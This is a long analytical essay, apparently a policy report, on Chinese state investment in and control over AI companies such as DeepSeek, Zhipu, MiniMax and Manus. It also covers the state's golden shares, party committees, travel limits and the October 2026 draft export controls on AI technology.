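Angela Huyue Zhang notes in The Wire China that the AI fund's RMB 60 billion came from the Big Fund's third phase, so adding these fund sizes together would count that money twice. The AI fund invests in everything from chip design to applications, and Zhang infers that its purpose, like the Big Fund's, is self-sufficiency.

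The NDRC hoped to raise RMB 1 trillion from public and private sources for the venture fund, which it intends for young companies in fields such as AI and quantum science. The fund will run for 20 years, about five years longer than most guidance funds, according to Recorded Future. A fund has to sell its holdings before it closes, so a longer life lets it back research that will take many years to pay off.

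### DeepSeek's first outside investors

DeepSeek relied on the trading profits of its parent, High-Flyer, until 2026. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the largest investor in DeepSeek's first sale of shares to outsiders was its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who put in about RMB 20 billion of his own money. In spring 2026, reports had spread that the Big Fund would lead the sale. A person familiar with the deal told Jiang that Liang had assured investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent.

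The state bought a small stake in DeepSeek through the National AI Industry Investment Fund. In July, China's company registry showed the fund as the owner of about 0.28 percent of the company, as 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported. The price is known only from press reports. A local news article by 郑 (2026), *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, puts it at about RMB 980 million. That would value the whole company at about RMB 350 billion, in line with other press estimates of RMB 330 to 400 billion.

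The AI fund got better terms than the other outside investors. The others put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, and they have no votes in DeepSeek. They also can't sell for five years and don't expect board seats, The Information, a technology news site, reported in June. The AI fund holds its shares directly, can vote them and is free to sell. Tencent invested about ten times as much without getting any of these rights. Still, the fund's 0.28 percent of the vote can't outweigh Liang's majority, and the reports don't mention a veto.

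Zhang expected the fund's investment to push DeepSeek towards Chinese chips, but DeepSeek was already working with Huawei before the fund became a shareholder that summer. The investment may still strengthen this cooperation.

### The October round

DeepSeek soon raised money again, and this time state-backed companies contributed far more. It has not disclosed the sum. Early in October, China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the round would raise at least RMB 80 billion, and possibly nearly 100 billion. CATL is a private company and the world's largest maker of electric car batteries. Later reports put the total at RMB 105.5 billion, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* gives a similar figure.

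Registry records from November support the higher figures. They list 31 new partners in the vehicle that holds the investors' shares, and 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, gives each partner's share of the vehicle's capital. Monolith, a venture capital firm, supplied 7.17 percent, and 杨 puts its investment at RMB 7.5 billion. If both numbers are right, the round totaled about RMB 105 billion.

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
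|---|---|---|
| Stake of new outside investors (registry) | 8.8% | 17.3% |
| Total raised, RMB billion (press) | 45 to 51 | 80 to 105.5 |
| Value of the company, RMB billion (press) | 330 to 400 | 615.5 |
| From Tencent, RMB billion (press) | 10 | 10 |
| From CATL, RMB billion (press) | 5 | 10 |
| From state-backed investors, RMB billion (press) | About 1 | About 28 |

The low figure for DeepSeek's first funding round, just over $6.7 billion, is a *Wall Street Journal* estimate reported in TechNews' *DeepSeek 完成首輪融資，估值在中國 AI 新創企業中最高* (2026).

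*DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026) cites media reports that state capital made up 27 percent of the second round. The registry shows a similar share. China Mobile and an arm of CITIC Securities, a state-backed broker, each supplied 7.7 percent of the vehicle's capital, a fund linked to the insurer China Life supplied 4.8 percent, and China Telecom supplied 2.9 percent. Two smaller investors connected to the investment bank CICC bring the total to about 25 percent.

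None of these investors received votes, according to 郑. A company 99 percent owned by Liang runs the vehicle they invested through, and IT之家's *DeepSeek关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026) puts Liang's total holding in DeepSeek at about 67 percent. People involved told 杨 that DeepSeek turned away at least one would-be investor, shared little information and rarely agreed to negotiate. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a vehicle.

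DeepSeek could be this demanding because it had more offers than it needed. It had initially sought RMB 50 billion. The state-backed investors also paid more for their shares than the AI fund had. The second round valued DeepSeek, excluding the new money, at RMB 510 billion, about 45 percent more than the AI fund's price had implied a few months earlier.

DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock exchange for technology companies, and reportedly hopes to list in 2027. The listing needs approval from the exchange and the securities regulator, which probably gives officials more influence over DeepSeek in the coming year than their shares do.

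### Zhipu, MiniMax and the older champions

In March 2025 Zhipu announced three funding rounds backed by local government investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, worth more than RMB 1.8 billion in total. MiniMax relied more on private backers such as Alibaba. Both companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised roughly $600 million each. Jiang reports that by mid-June Zhipu had a market value of $95 billion and MiniMax $17.7 billion. The cities invested when Zhipu was worth far less and private capital was harder to find. At the June valuation, RMB 1.8 billion would buy only a tiny part of the company.

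The state also owns little of most older AI companies. Cheng and Lim examined 15 companies that the science ministry named "AI National Champions" between 2017 and 2019, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei. The state owned 6.17 percent of them on average in December 2024, but it owned nothing in ten of them and 41.6 percent of Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras.

These figures probably understate the state's presence. Cheng and Lim counted shares in each group's parent company or main operating business, but state investors sometimes buy into subsidiaries. A fund controlled by the internet regulator, for instance, has small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. Cheng and Lim are also inconsistent about who controls Ping An, an insurer. They write in one place that state-backed shareholders control it, and in another that it has no controlling shareholder.

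A minority shareholder can have a say in strategy. When a subsidiary of the state-owned operator China Mobile bought 15 percent of iFlytek, which makes speech recognition software, iFlytek set up a strategy committee with at least one member chosen by the new shareholder. The committee advises on long-term plans, large investments and research priorities. Cheng and Lim conclude that the state prefers this kind of influence to ownership because founders can still act quickly and because foreign regulators are less suspicious of a company that looks private. Their evidence shows that the state takes part in strategy discussions, but not how often its representatives change a decision.

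### Selling to the state

When China Mobile bought shares in iFlytek, the two companies also agreed to work together on voice technology, customer service and other products. DeepSeek's new shareholders could likewise be both investors and business partners. 刘 notes that telecommunications operators can connect a model developer to the many businesses that buy their cloud services. If China Telecom sells DeepSeek's models to a state-owned steelmaker, for example, the revenue depends on two state enterprises even though no government office has signed a contract.

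Government agencies buy AI directly for city management, policing and administration. An agency usually describes what it needs, chooses a supplier through a tender, and has the supplier adapt its product. Public money therefore funds development as well as finished software.

Model developers differ greatly in how much they depend on state customers. Zhipu's prospectus lists revenue of about RMB 312 million for 2024, roughly 85 percent of it from installing models on customers' own computers. Government offices and state enterprises often want this because it keeps their data on site, but private companies buy it too, so 85 percent is only an upper limit on the share of Zhipu's revenue that comes from state installations. MiniMax earned more than 70 percent of its revenue outside China in the first nine months of 2025, mostly from consumer apps, so losing every Chinese government contract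 would do it little harm.

Local governments can help a company earn money without buying anything from it. They offer tax relief, cheap land and compute vouchers, and they sometimes apply rules leniently. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run fully driverless taxis on public roads, although China had no national law on who would be liable for an accident. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 driverless taxis in the city. One hit a pedestrian that year, which drew new attention to safety and insurance.

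Cheng and Lim use such cases to argue that China regulates AI largely through incentives, and that companies have bargaining power because they can choose between cities. Their argument usefully corrects the idea that Beijing simply gives orders. It applies better to robotaxis and delivery drones, which need a particular city's permission, than to a chatbot that people use nationwide.

### Do suppliers get government data?

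Many researchers believe that the Chinese state gives AI companies data that is more valuable to them than money. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that companies became more innovative after winning public security contracts, even in their commercial products. They attributed much of this to government surveillance data, which the companies could use to improve their algorithms.

Cheng and Lim came to a different view after reading two government contracts. One required Yitu, which supplied face recognition to the Nanjing department of the Shanghai railway police, to hand over its custom-made source code and documents, return all the data and delete its own copies. The other requires Huawei, which provides cloud services to the Sichuan provincial government, to destroy its copies of government data when the project ends or pay a penalty of 30 percent of the contract's value.

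Cheng and Lim also argue that companies often have good reasons to prefer other data, such as public datasets, their own records, or synthetic data, which is computer-generated to resemble real data. These carry less legal risk. They think the extra patents that follow a government contract come from the customer's money and the work of adapting products to the customer's needs.

Two contracts and a handful of interviews are too little evidence to settle the matter. They show that the state restricts access to its data, but there is less evidence that companies prefer alternatives. That claim rests partly on one chip engineer, who said that companies would rather not risk breaking the law. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that companies may share data informally. A supplier can also learn a lot during a contract, and its engineers may remember which methods worked even after deleting every photograph.

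The dispute matters less for today's leading models than for face recognition. Large language models learn mainly from text and code, so railway camera footage would be of little use to them. According to DeepSeek's technical papers, which Cheng and Lim cite, the company trains its models on public web data and public datasets.

### How does this compare with American investment?

Private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024 and $9 billion in China, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Chinese state money narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Using the same count of deals, Recorded Future estimates that Chinese guidance funds invested almost $17 billion a year in AI companies between 2013 and 2023.

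That figure is higher than Stanford's total for all private investment in China, but the two are hardly comparable. The economists who studied guidance funds used a very broad definition of an AI company and found more than 9,000, while a database that Recorded Future uses to track private investment covers only 2,100. Guidance funds also contain private money, and private totals probably include some guidance fund money, so adding the two would count some investments twice.

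The state's measured share of a firm's funding can depend heavily on which investors count as the state. DeepSeek, for example, raised up to RMB 156.5 billion in its two rounds. The national AI fund supplied less than 1 percent of this, but the state's share rises to about 19 percent if China Mobile, China Telecom and the other state-backed investors are included.

Government budgets are no easier to compare. The US government budgeted $11.2 billion for research on AI and information technology in 2025, but much of that was for computing in general. Recorded Future estimated, with low confidence, that China's central government spends several billion dollars a year on AI research. Research grants are also hard to compare with guidance funds, because grants pay for work that may never earn anything, while the funds buy shares to sell later.

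These totals exclude what large companies such as Alibaba spend from their own profits. American companies' capital spending on AI was on course to exceed $320 billion in 2025 alone.

The Chinese figures also went out of date quickly. DeepSeek's two rounds raised about $23 billion, more than twice what Stanford counted for all of China in 2024. But OpenAI had announced a single round of $40 billion in March 2025. The American lead in private money is large enough to remain despite all these problems of definition. Claims that one government spends more than the other are much less certain.

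### Waste, or a whole supply chain?

Critics of Chinese state investment point to corruption and failed projects, especially in chips. In 2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption investigators opened a case against Ding Wenwu, the head of the Big Fund. Hongxin, a Wuhan chipmaker backed by local government, planned to invest RMB 128 billion but collapsed without selling a chip. Cities have built computing centres that are partly idle, which suggests that local governments also duplicate one another's work.

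Zhang thinks this criticism misses a change in strategy. Zhang and the economist S. Alex Yang compare the Chinese state to a company running a digital platform, which attracts participants with subsidies, sets rules for how they deal with one another and makes it hard for them to leave. On this view, judging a state investment by its own profits is a mistake. Money for DeepSeek could increase demand for Huawei's chips. That would encourage programmers to write software for the chips, making them more useful to the next developer.

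The argument for state funding is strongest for chips. Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's products, so private investors had little reason to fund years of work on an inferior substitute. The Big Fund did, and by early 2023 it held minority stakes in at least 74 chip companies. Huawei now mass-produces AI chips, although reportedly only about 40 percent of the chips it made in 2025 worked, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Once the United States restricted exports, even an expensive and inefficient domestic industry became valuable to China.

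The argument that state investment fills a gap in the market is weaker for the leading model developers. DeepSeek was offered more private money than it would accept, so state-backed investors mostly took up shares that others wanted. They may make a good profit, but they did not supply money that DeepSeek would otherwise have lacked.

Zhang's defence is also hard to test, because its supporters can describe almost any loss as a contribution to the wider supply chain. A fair test would be whether customers buy the chips when they are free to choose. They can't choose freely while Beijing restricts the use of Nvidia's H200, so Huawei's sales are weak evidence of whether the state spent its money well.

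Another possible drawback of state shareholding is that a government may hesitate to act against an AI company it partly owns, on safety or anything else. Zhang raises this conflict only about the United States, but it also exists in China. State-backed investors now have an interest of nearly 5 percent in DeepSeek, most of it bought at the October price, and they would lose money if a regulator delayed its next model.

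## What direct powers does the state hold over owners, staff and exports?

The state's shares in DeepSeek give it little control, but it has other powers over private AI companies. Officials can keep a company's founders in the country, cancel its sale to a foreign buyer and decide which of its technologies may leave China. The state can also buy shares with special rights, and the Communist Party can run an organisation inside the company.

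### Golden shares

A golden share is a small state shareholding that carries special rights, such as a board seat or a veto. In Chinese internet companies, the state buys a stake, typically 1 percent, in a Chinese subsidiary that needs licences to operate. The parent company's shareholders, who may be foreign, keep their shares.

In the best-known case, an investment vehicle backed by the internet regulator, the CAC, and other state bodies bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021. One of the subsidiary's three board seats went to Wu Shugang, an official with a background in internet propaganda. According to the Financial Times, the director can vote on strategy, investment and senior executives' pay, and can choose who oversees content on the company's Chinese platforms. Weibo, a social media company, had sold a similar stake the year before. It has told American investors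 that the holder can appoint a director and veto some decisions about content and fundraising.

The regulator's fund later bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent, but those purchases concerned online media more than AI. There seem to be no public reports of golden shares at Zhipu, MiniMax or Moonshot. The closest equivalent at DeepSeek is the national AI fund's small voting stake.

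Very little is public about how state directors have used their powers. ByteDance has said that the stake helps it meet Chinese licensing rules and has no bearing on TikTok. Nye and Sun think that golden shares and other visible controls can't fully explain why technology companies have changed direction, since private businesses have often resisted orders from above. Their argument is reasonable for the younger AI companies but weaker for ByteDance. Managers who expect a state director to object will probably drop a plan before the board meets. To an outsider, they would seem to be anticipating the state's wishes, even though they dropped the plan because of the director's vote.

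### Party committees

The Communist Party also reaches companies through its own members. Its constitution requires a workplace with three or more full party members to form a party organisation, and Chinese company law requires companies to support that organisation's activities. By the party's count, 73 percent of private companies had a party organisation at the end of 2017.

In a state-owned enterprise, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the committee has a weaker role. It must promote party policy, see that the company obeys the law, guide the trade union and look after employees' interests, but it has no legal right to overrule the owners. Its influence depends largely on who its members are. In 2018 the secretary of ByteDance's committee, Zhang Fuping, was also a vice-president, which gave the party a voice in management.

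Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have party committees too. Less is publicly known about DeepSeek and Moonshot, though companies of their size almost certainly employ at least three party members.

The clearest public example of party work at one of these companies concerns censorship. In April 2018 regulators closed a popular ByteDance joke app. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised and promised to strengthen party work in the company and increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The regulators forced these changes. There is no comparable public evidence of a party committee choosing an AI company's research projects or delaying a model.

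### Limits on travel

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report the trip beforehand and brief officials afterwards. Officials feared that travellers would reveal secrets, or that Washington would have an executive detained as a bargaining chip. Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at American request in 2018.

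Soon afterwards, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel freely and that the parent company, High-Flyer, was holding their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the government has published no rule on which AI staff need permission to leave the country. It is unclear whether officials asked High-Flyer to collect the passports or the company did so as a precaution.

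These measures matter because much of an AI company's knowledge is in its engineers' heads. If a government controls the export of documents and model files but lets the whole team move abroad, it keeps little of that knowledge. The founders of Manus tested how far a company could go in moving its team abroad.

### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent that a Chinese start-up of the same name launched in spring 2025. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article on the new export controls, gives most of the story up to August 2026:

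- **Summer 2025:** Manus moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore.
- **December 2025:** Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion and build the agent into its own products.
- **Within two weeks:** Several Chinese ministries began a joint investigation.
- **March 2026:** The Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving China during the review.
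- **April 2026:** The NDRC's office for reviewing the security of foreign investments prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.
- **August 2026:** Manus announced that its acquisition by Meta was over and that it was an independent company again.

In October, Manus raised more than $500 million in its first funding round since its split from Meta (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). It was also reopening its Beijing office and hiring heavily. The Chinese government had therefore kept the company out of American ownership without destroying it, and some of its work was returning to China.

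荣 describes Manus as a product developed in China, packaged in a Singapore "shell company" and sold to an American giant. The Fudan Development Institute, a think tank at a Shanghai university, compared the move to Singapore to taking a bath, presumably to wash off the company's Chinese origins. "Shell" is unfair, because Manus had moved its headquarters and core staff. But the NDRC evidently thought the move had not put Manus beyond its authority. It used its powers over foreign investment to stop the sale, before the new export rules existed.

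Other founders now have good reason to doubt that a Singapore address will free them to sell to an American buyer. The case is weaker evidence about teams that leave early and stay away. If the report of the travel ban is right, officials had two of the founders within reach, which must have made the order much easier to enforce.

New State Council rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. 荣 sees them as a way to control where AI companies put their people and shares, while the export catalogue defines which technologies count as core national assets.

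### The talks of summer 2026

Officials were also discussing general limits on what AI companies could send abroad. The closed-door talks began in June 2026, according to *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, from the commentator's newsletter Gradient Flow. The commerce ministry led them, and the NDRC took part. The talks reportedly covered foreign funding and foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed.

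A Financial Times report made the talks widely known on 21 July. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the companies that officials consulted. According to Gradient Flow, the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The only written proposal known at that point was an unofficial one from a round table of legal scholars.

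Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, discussed the talks on the Trivium China Podcast. In this analysis, Beijing was trying to keep Chinese models competitive while limiting security risks. These aims conflict most over open-weight models, which have won Chinese developers many foreign users but which Beijing can't recall once they are published.

### The export catalogue and TikTok

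The commerce and science ministries already had a suitable tool, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation, shows that the catalogue has two parts. The first lists technologies that companies may not export at all, and the second, which is much longer, lists those they may export only with permission.

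In August 2020, the Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business. Within weeks of its first order, the two ministries added personalised recommendation technology to the restricted part of the catalogue. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell the algorithm that chooses each user's videos, as well as Washington's approval of the buyer.

The US and Chinese governments took more than five years to reach a settlement over TikTok. In January 2026, ByteDance gave American investors led by Oracle a majority stake in a joint venture for TikTok's US business. Nye and Sun report that ByteDance kept control of the global platform and its underlying algorithm. They see this as proof that alignment with the state now comes before commercial interests.

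ByteDance was at least partly obeying a command when it kept its algorithm, because export law already restricted what it could hand over. It did not have to guess what Beijing wanted. It also had an obvious commercial reason to keep the algorithm, which it uses in the rest of the world.

### The draft of 16 October 2026

On 16 October the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. They would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the export of the other 26. The ministries set out the plan in Announcement No. 48, 商务部 (2026), and invited comments until 15 November.

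The main AI items are these:

| Field | Ban on export | Export only with a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on "core data" | Models trained on "important data", and the core technology of the largest or most capable models |
| Agents | High-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work | Other agents above set performance levels |
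| Cybersecurity | AI that generates and alters malicious code | AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities |
| Chips and clusters | None | Design of AI chips, and fast connections for large computing clusters |

The two data categories come from China's data laws. Core data concerns national security, the most vital parts of the economy, essential public welfare or major public interests. Important data, a wider category one level down, is information that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked, altered or misused. Detailed records of a region's power grid might fall into either category, depending on how sensitive the authorities consider them.

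Companies could not export a model trained on core data, but could export one trained on important data with a licence, regardless of the model's size. The ban applies to models that "provide services" after training on core data, according to the wording reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Most commercial chatbots learn from public text, so the ban probably matters most for specialised models that companies build for ministries, hospitals or state-owned enterprises.

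Other models come under the restrictions because of their size or ability. According to 荣, a large model's core technology needs a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform on numbers.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.
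- Its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The first threshold, 10²⁶ operations, is high for a Chinese company. A common estimate of training compute multiplies six by the number of parameters active at any moment and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or one-thirtieth of the threshold. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump has since revoked, used the same threshold to decide which developers had to report to the US government.

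More Chinese models pass the second threshold. 荣 lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but 荣 counts it among the world's ten best models.

That last condition will be hard to apply, because rankings differ and change quickly. No Chinese model was in Artificial Analysis's top ten in December 2026, so on that ranking the condition would have restricted nothing. A developer could also lose the freedom to export a model's technology when the model rises in the rankings, then regain it when foreign competitors release better ones.

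The conditions for agents are more detailed. An agent comes under one set of restrictions if it passes any of these tests:

| Ability | Minimum performance |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into at least 20 steps with 80 percent accuracy, and completes 90 percent of them |
| Teamwork | Runs at least 60 agents at once with 85 percent consistency, in no more than twice the time a single agent takes |
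| Using tools | Handles at least 200 outside tools, chooses the right one 90 percent of the time, and succeeds 90 percent of the time when combining three or more |

These numbers are less exact than they look because they depend on which tasks the tester chooses. An agent might complete 90 percent of the steps in booking a holiday and far fewer in repairing a large program. Exporters must judge for themselves whether they have to register.

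### Using a model or moving it

Chinese companies can offer a model abroad in several ways, which the ministries would treat very differently. The main test is whether a restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to a statement by the commerce ministry's spokesperson that 凤凰网 published in full. When a customer in Brazil uses a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, only questions and answers cross the border. If the company installs the model on the customer's own servers, the technology itself has moved.

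| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software service | Not a technology export |
| Lightweight version on a user's own device | Not a technology export |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Export, normally with a licence |
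| New open-source release | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Model already public through open source | Outside the controls |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. When a developer first publishes a restricted model's weights, it exports the technology and needs a licence, which the ministry promises to grant automatically. The spokesperson described the process as "report and export at once". After publication, the controls no longer cover the model because it is in the public domain. The ministry would also grant automatic licences for joint research abroad, work on international standards, chip manufacturing at foreign factories, and computing centres that Chinese companies build and run overseas.

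For this reason, 荣 expects little practical effect on DeepSeek V4-Pro or the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu could not use the public-domain exemption. Baidu could still sell access through an API, but would need a licence to install the model on, for example, a foreign bank's servers.

The arrangement is lenient towards open source, in line with the support for open models in other national plans. But export law currently lets developers publish weights whenever they like, whereas under the draft, the developer of a restricted model would first have to tell the government. This would give the ministry a procedure for stopping a particular release, which it could use by making the licence less automatic.

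### The duty to register

The bans and licences will apply only once the ministries adopt the revised catalogue, but the duty to register began on 16 October. Until the final version takes effect, 商务部 requires exporters to register before they export any listed technology, and the duty extends to exports already under way. It applies when a company:

- transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for instance by selling a patent;
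- licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- comes under foreign ownership or control while it owns the technology; or
- receives a notice from the ministry telling it to register.

The company gives details of itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the deal. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at BZW Law Firm, notes in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) that this goes beyond traditional technology transfers and could affect investments and company sales. A company in Manus's position would have to register its sale if it still held listed technology in China. An ordinary minority investment by a foreign fund would not have to be registered, so the draft covers only part of the foreign funding that officials discussed in the summer.

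On 22 October an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights" (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). The account did not identify the models, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions.

The Ministry of Commerce (商务部) describes a duty to supply information and mentions no approval, although the wording suggests that the two companies had received permission. Foreigners had long been using both companies' models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the registrations concern the transfer and licensing of the technology, which foreign users of an app or API never needed. The registrations may have served mainly to reassure, since they showed within a week that two well-known developers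 could go through the process quickly.

Companies had some influence on the text. Two lawyers from Beijing Dacheng Law Offices who took part in the consultations told the same state-linked account that officials had changed some of the AI controls after the first draft, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. Such an account has every reason to present the process as cooperative, but the long list of automatic licences makes the lawyers' claim believable.

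The ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December 2026, three weeks after comments closed. Their previous revision, on battery technology, took just over six months from draft to final version. At the same pace, the AI controls would take effect in late April 2027, and companies would keep registering until then.

### Misuse, advantage or leverage?

The commerce ministry says it wants to keep AI safe and under human control. Its spokesperson warned that AI that writes and alters malicious code could attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that non-state groups might obtain it. The draft's cybersecurity items support this explanation, since the ministry would ban exports of AI that writes malicious code but only restrict exports of vulnerability-finding AI, which defenders also need to repair their software. The draft's biomedical part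 would ban exports of certain technology for handling dangerous microbes.

Concern about misuse explains the rest of the AI list less well. Leaving API access uncontrolled is defensible, because a company that runs its own model can refuse requests and block users. But open releases would get automatic licences, even though a developer can't refuse requests or block users once it has published the weights. The top-ten condition measures how competitive a model is, although a model ranked twelfth could be just as useful to a criminal.

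Keeping an economic advantage explains more of these choices. The ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced, which makes sense for protecting a lead but not for preventing harm, since old malicious software can still do damage. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the party-owned newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who say that the country now exports technology as well as importing it and must stop core technologies from flowing out. Of the 40 technologies, 12 concern the manufacture of solar panels, an industry in which China leads the world. CSET similarly interprets the addition of battery technology in 2025 as a sign of China's confidence that it leads the field.

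Open source is the main problem for this reading, because a company can't keep its best model a trade secret if it gives the model away. Chinese leaders may think widespread foreign use is worth more than secrecy, at least while American companies have better closed models. The controls would then protect what developers don't publish, such as training methods and closed models, and let companies earn money abroad through APIs.

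Some evidence also suggests that Beijing is using the draft to bargain with Washington. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as part of China's competition with the United States. The two governments had recently agreed, after a visit by Xi, to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and start talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator quoted by China Money Network, thought the draft showed how fragile their truce was and warned that Washington might respond with its own restrictions.

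The commerce ministry denies any such motive. In Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), it calls the revision routine and says it targets no country. Officials had been consulting companies since June and had worked out detailed technical thresholds, so they did not improvise the list in response to one American decision. The threat is also weak for now, because the leading American developers are ahead of their Chinese competitors and can download Chinese open-weight models for free.

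TikTok is the best reason to take the bargaining explanation seriously. An entry added to the catalogue in 2020 gave Beijing a say in the app's sale, which Washington was trying to force. The new entries would give it a similar say over many more companies, whether or not officials wrote them for that purpose. Beijing can also use them to reward friends, and the ministry promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025, when they need Chinese technology for joint projects or training.

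## How closely do private firms follow the state?

Between 2020 and 2022, Chinese officials used their powers against several of the country's biggest technology companies. This campaign, known as the tech crackdown, ended around the time ChatGPT appeared. Researchers disagree about how much the memory of it explains what AI companies do now, and about whether the companies follow the state or just share some of its goals.

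### The crackdown of 2020–2022

The two best-known cases had different causes. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute. In April 2021, the competition authority fined Alibaba RMB 18.2 billion, a record at the time, for monopolistic practices. The Carnegie Endowment lists these as separate cases, although Nye and Sun write as if Ant's push to go public had brought on the fine.

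Didi, a ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York in June 2021. Within days the internet regulator, the CAC, opened a cybersecurity investigation, and a year later it fined Didi RMB 8 billion. The CAC accused the company of pretending to comply while working against its regulators. Nye and Sun rely heavily on this case because Didi went ahead with the listing on its own and was punished.

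According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese leaders thought the country could withstand the effects of these measures. The economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021, and many officials believed that China had largely caught up in AI because its companies dominated the world market for face recognition. The leaders also wrecked most of the for-profit tutoring industry. In *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector*, Matthew Johnson argues that Xi Jinping had a larger purpose and set out from mid-2021 to restore the party's political authority across the whole economy.

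The campaign also made private money harder to find. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that US dollar funds supplied nearly 14 percent of the money raised for Chinese venture capital in 2021 but barely 1 percent by early 2025. American limits on investing in Chinese technology caused part of that fall. After the crackdown, young companies had fewer alternatives to state investors.

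### The recovery

China's economy grew by only 3.1 percent in 2022, and by June 2023 youth unemployment was above 20 percent. The government needed private companies again, so they had more room to object. In April 2023 the CAC proposed rules for generative AI that would have made developers guarantee that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no developer could do. Scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final rules, issued in July, were softer.

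Companies therefore help write some of the policy they later follow. Similarly, a study by Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu, summarised in Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven*, found that companies such as ByteDance and DeepSeek shape the safeguards on Chinese AI alongside regulators.

On 17 February 2025, Xi held a symposium with leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, the first in about six years. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, attended after largely disappearing from public life in 2020 (The Japan Times, 2025). Xi promised private companies the same protection as state-owned ones, according to China Observers' *Xi Jinping's Grand Bargain*. But he also told the entrepreneurs that they "must unify thinking and action" with the party, in Nye and Sun's translation.

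The Private Economy Promotion Law followed at the end of April and wrote protections for private entrepreneurs into statute. Many observers saw it as a regulatory retreat, though Nye and Sun call it a political statement of intent. A *Foreign Affairs* article summarised in ThinkTankWeekly's *China's Private Sector Pivot* (2026) describes a trade in which companies get more predictable rules and the party keeps them in line with its goals through golden shares and party cells.

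The law's value depends on whether officials obey it. Asia Society's *Can China Reconcile Private-Sector Vitality with State-Led Innovation?* finds that property rights, dispute resolution and consistent enforcement are still weak, and criticizes the system for asking entrepreneurs to be "obedient innovators". DeepSeek's experience in 2025 supports this view. After its R1 model became famous, officials in its home province of Zhejiang reportedly began screening investors before they could meet its managers, and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Managers who can't rely on the courts have good reason to keep trying to anticipate what officials want.

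### The argument for proactive alignment

Nye and Sun base their thesis on that kind of guessing. They argue that punishment taught companies what happens to those that defy the state, which also controls resources they can't do without. A company that waits for instructions risks both a penalty and the loss of those resources, so managers adopt the state's priorities before being told to. On this view, Beijing needs fewer crackdowns because companies now restrain themselves.

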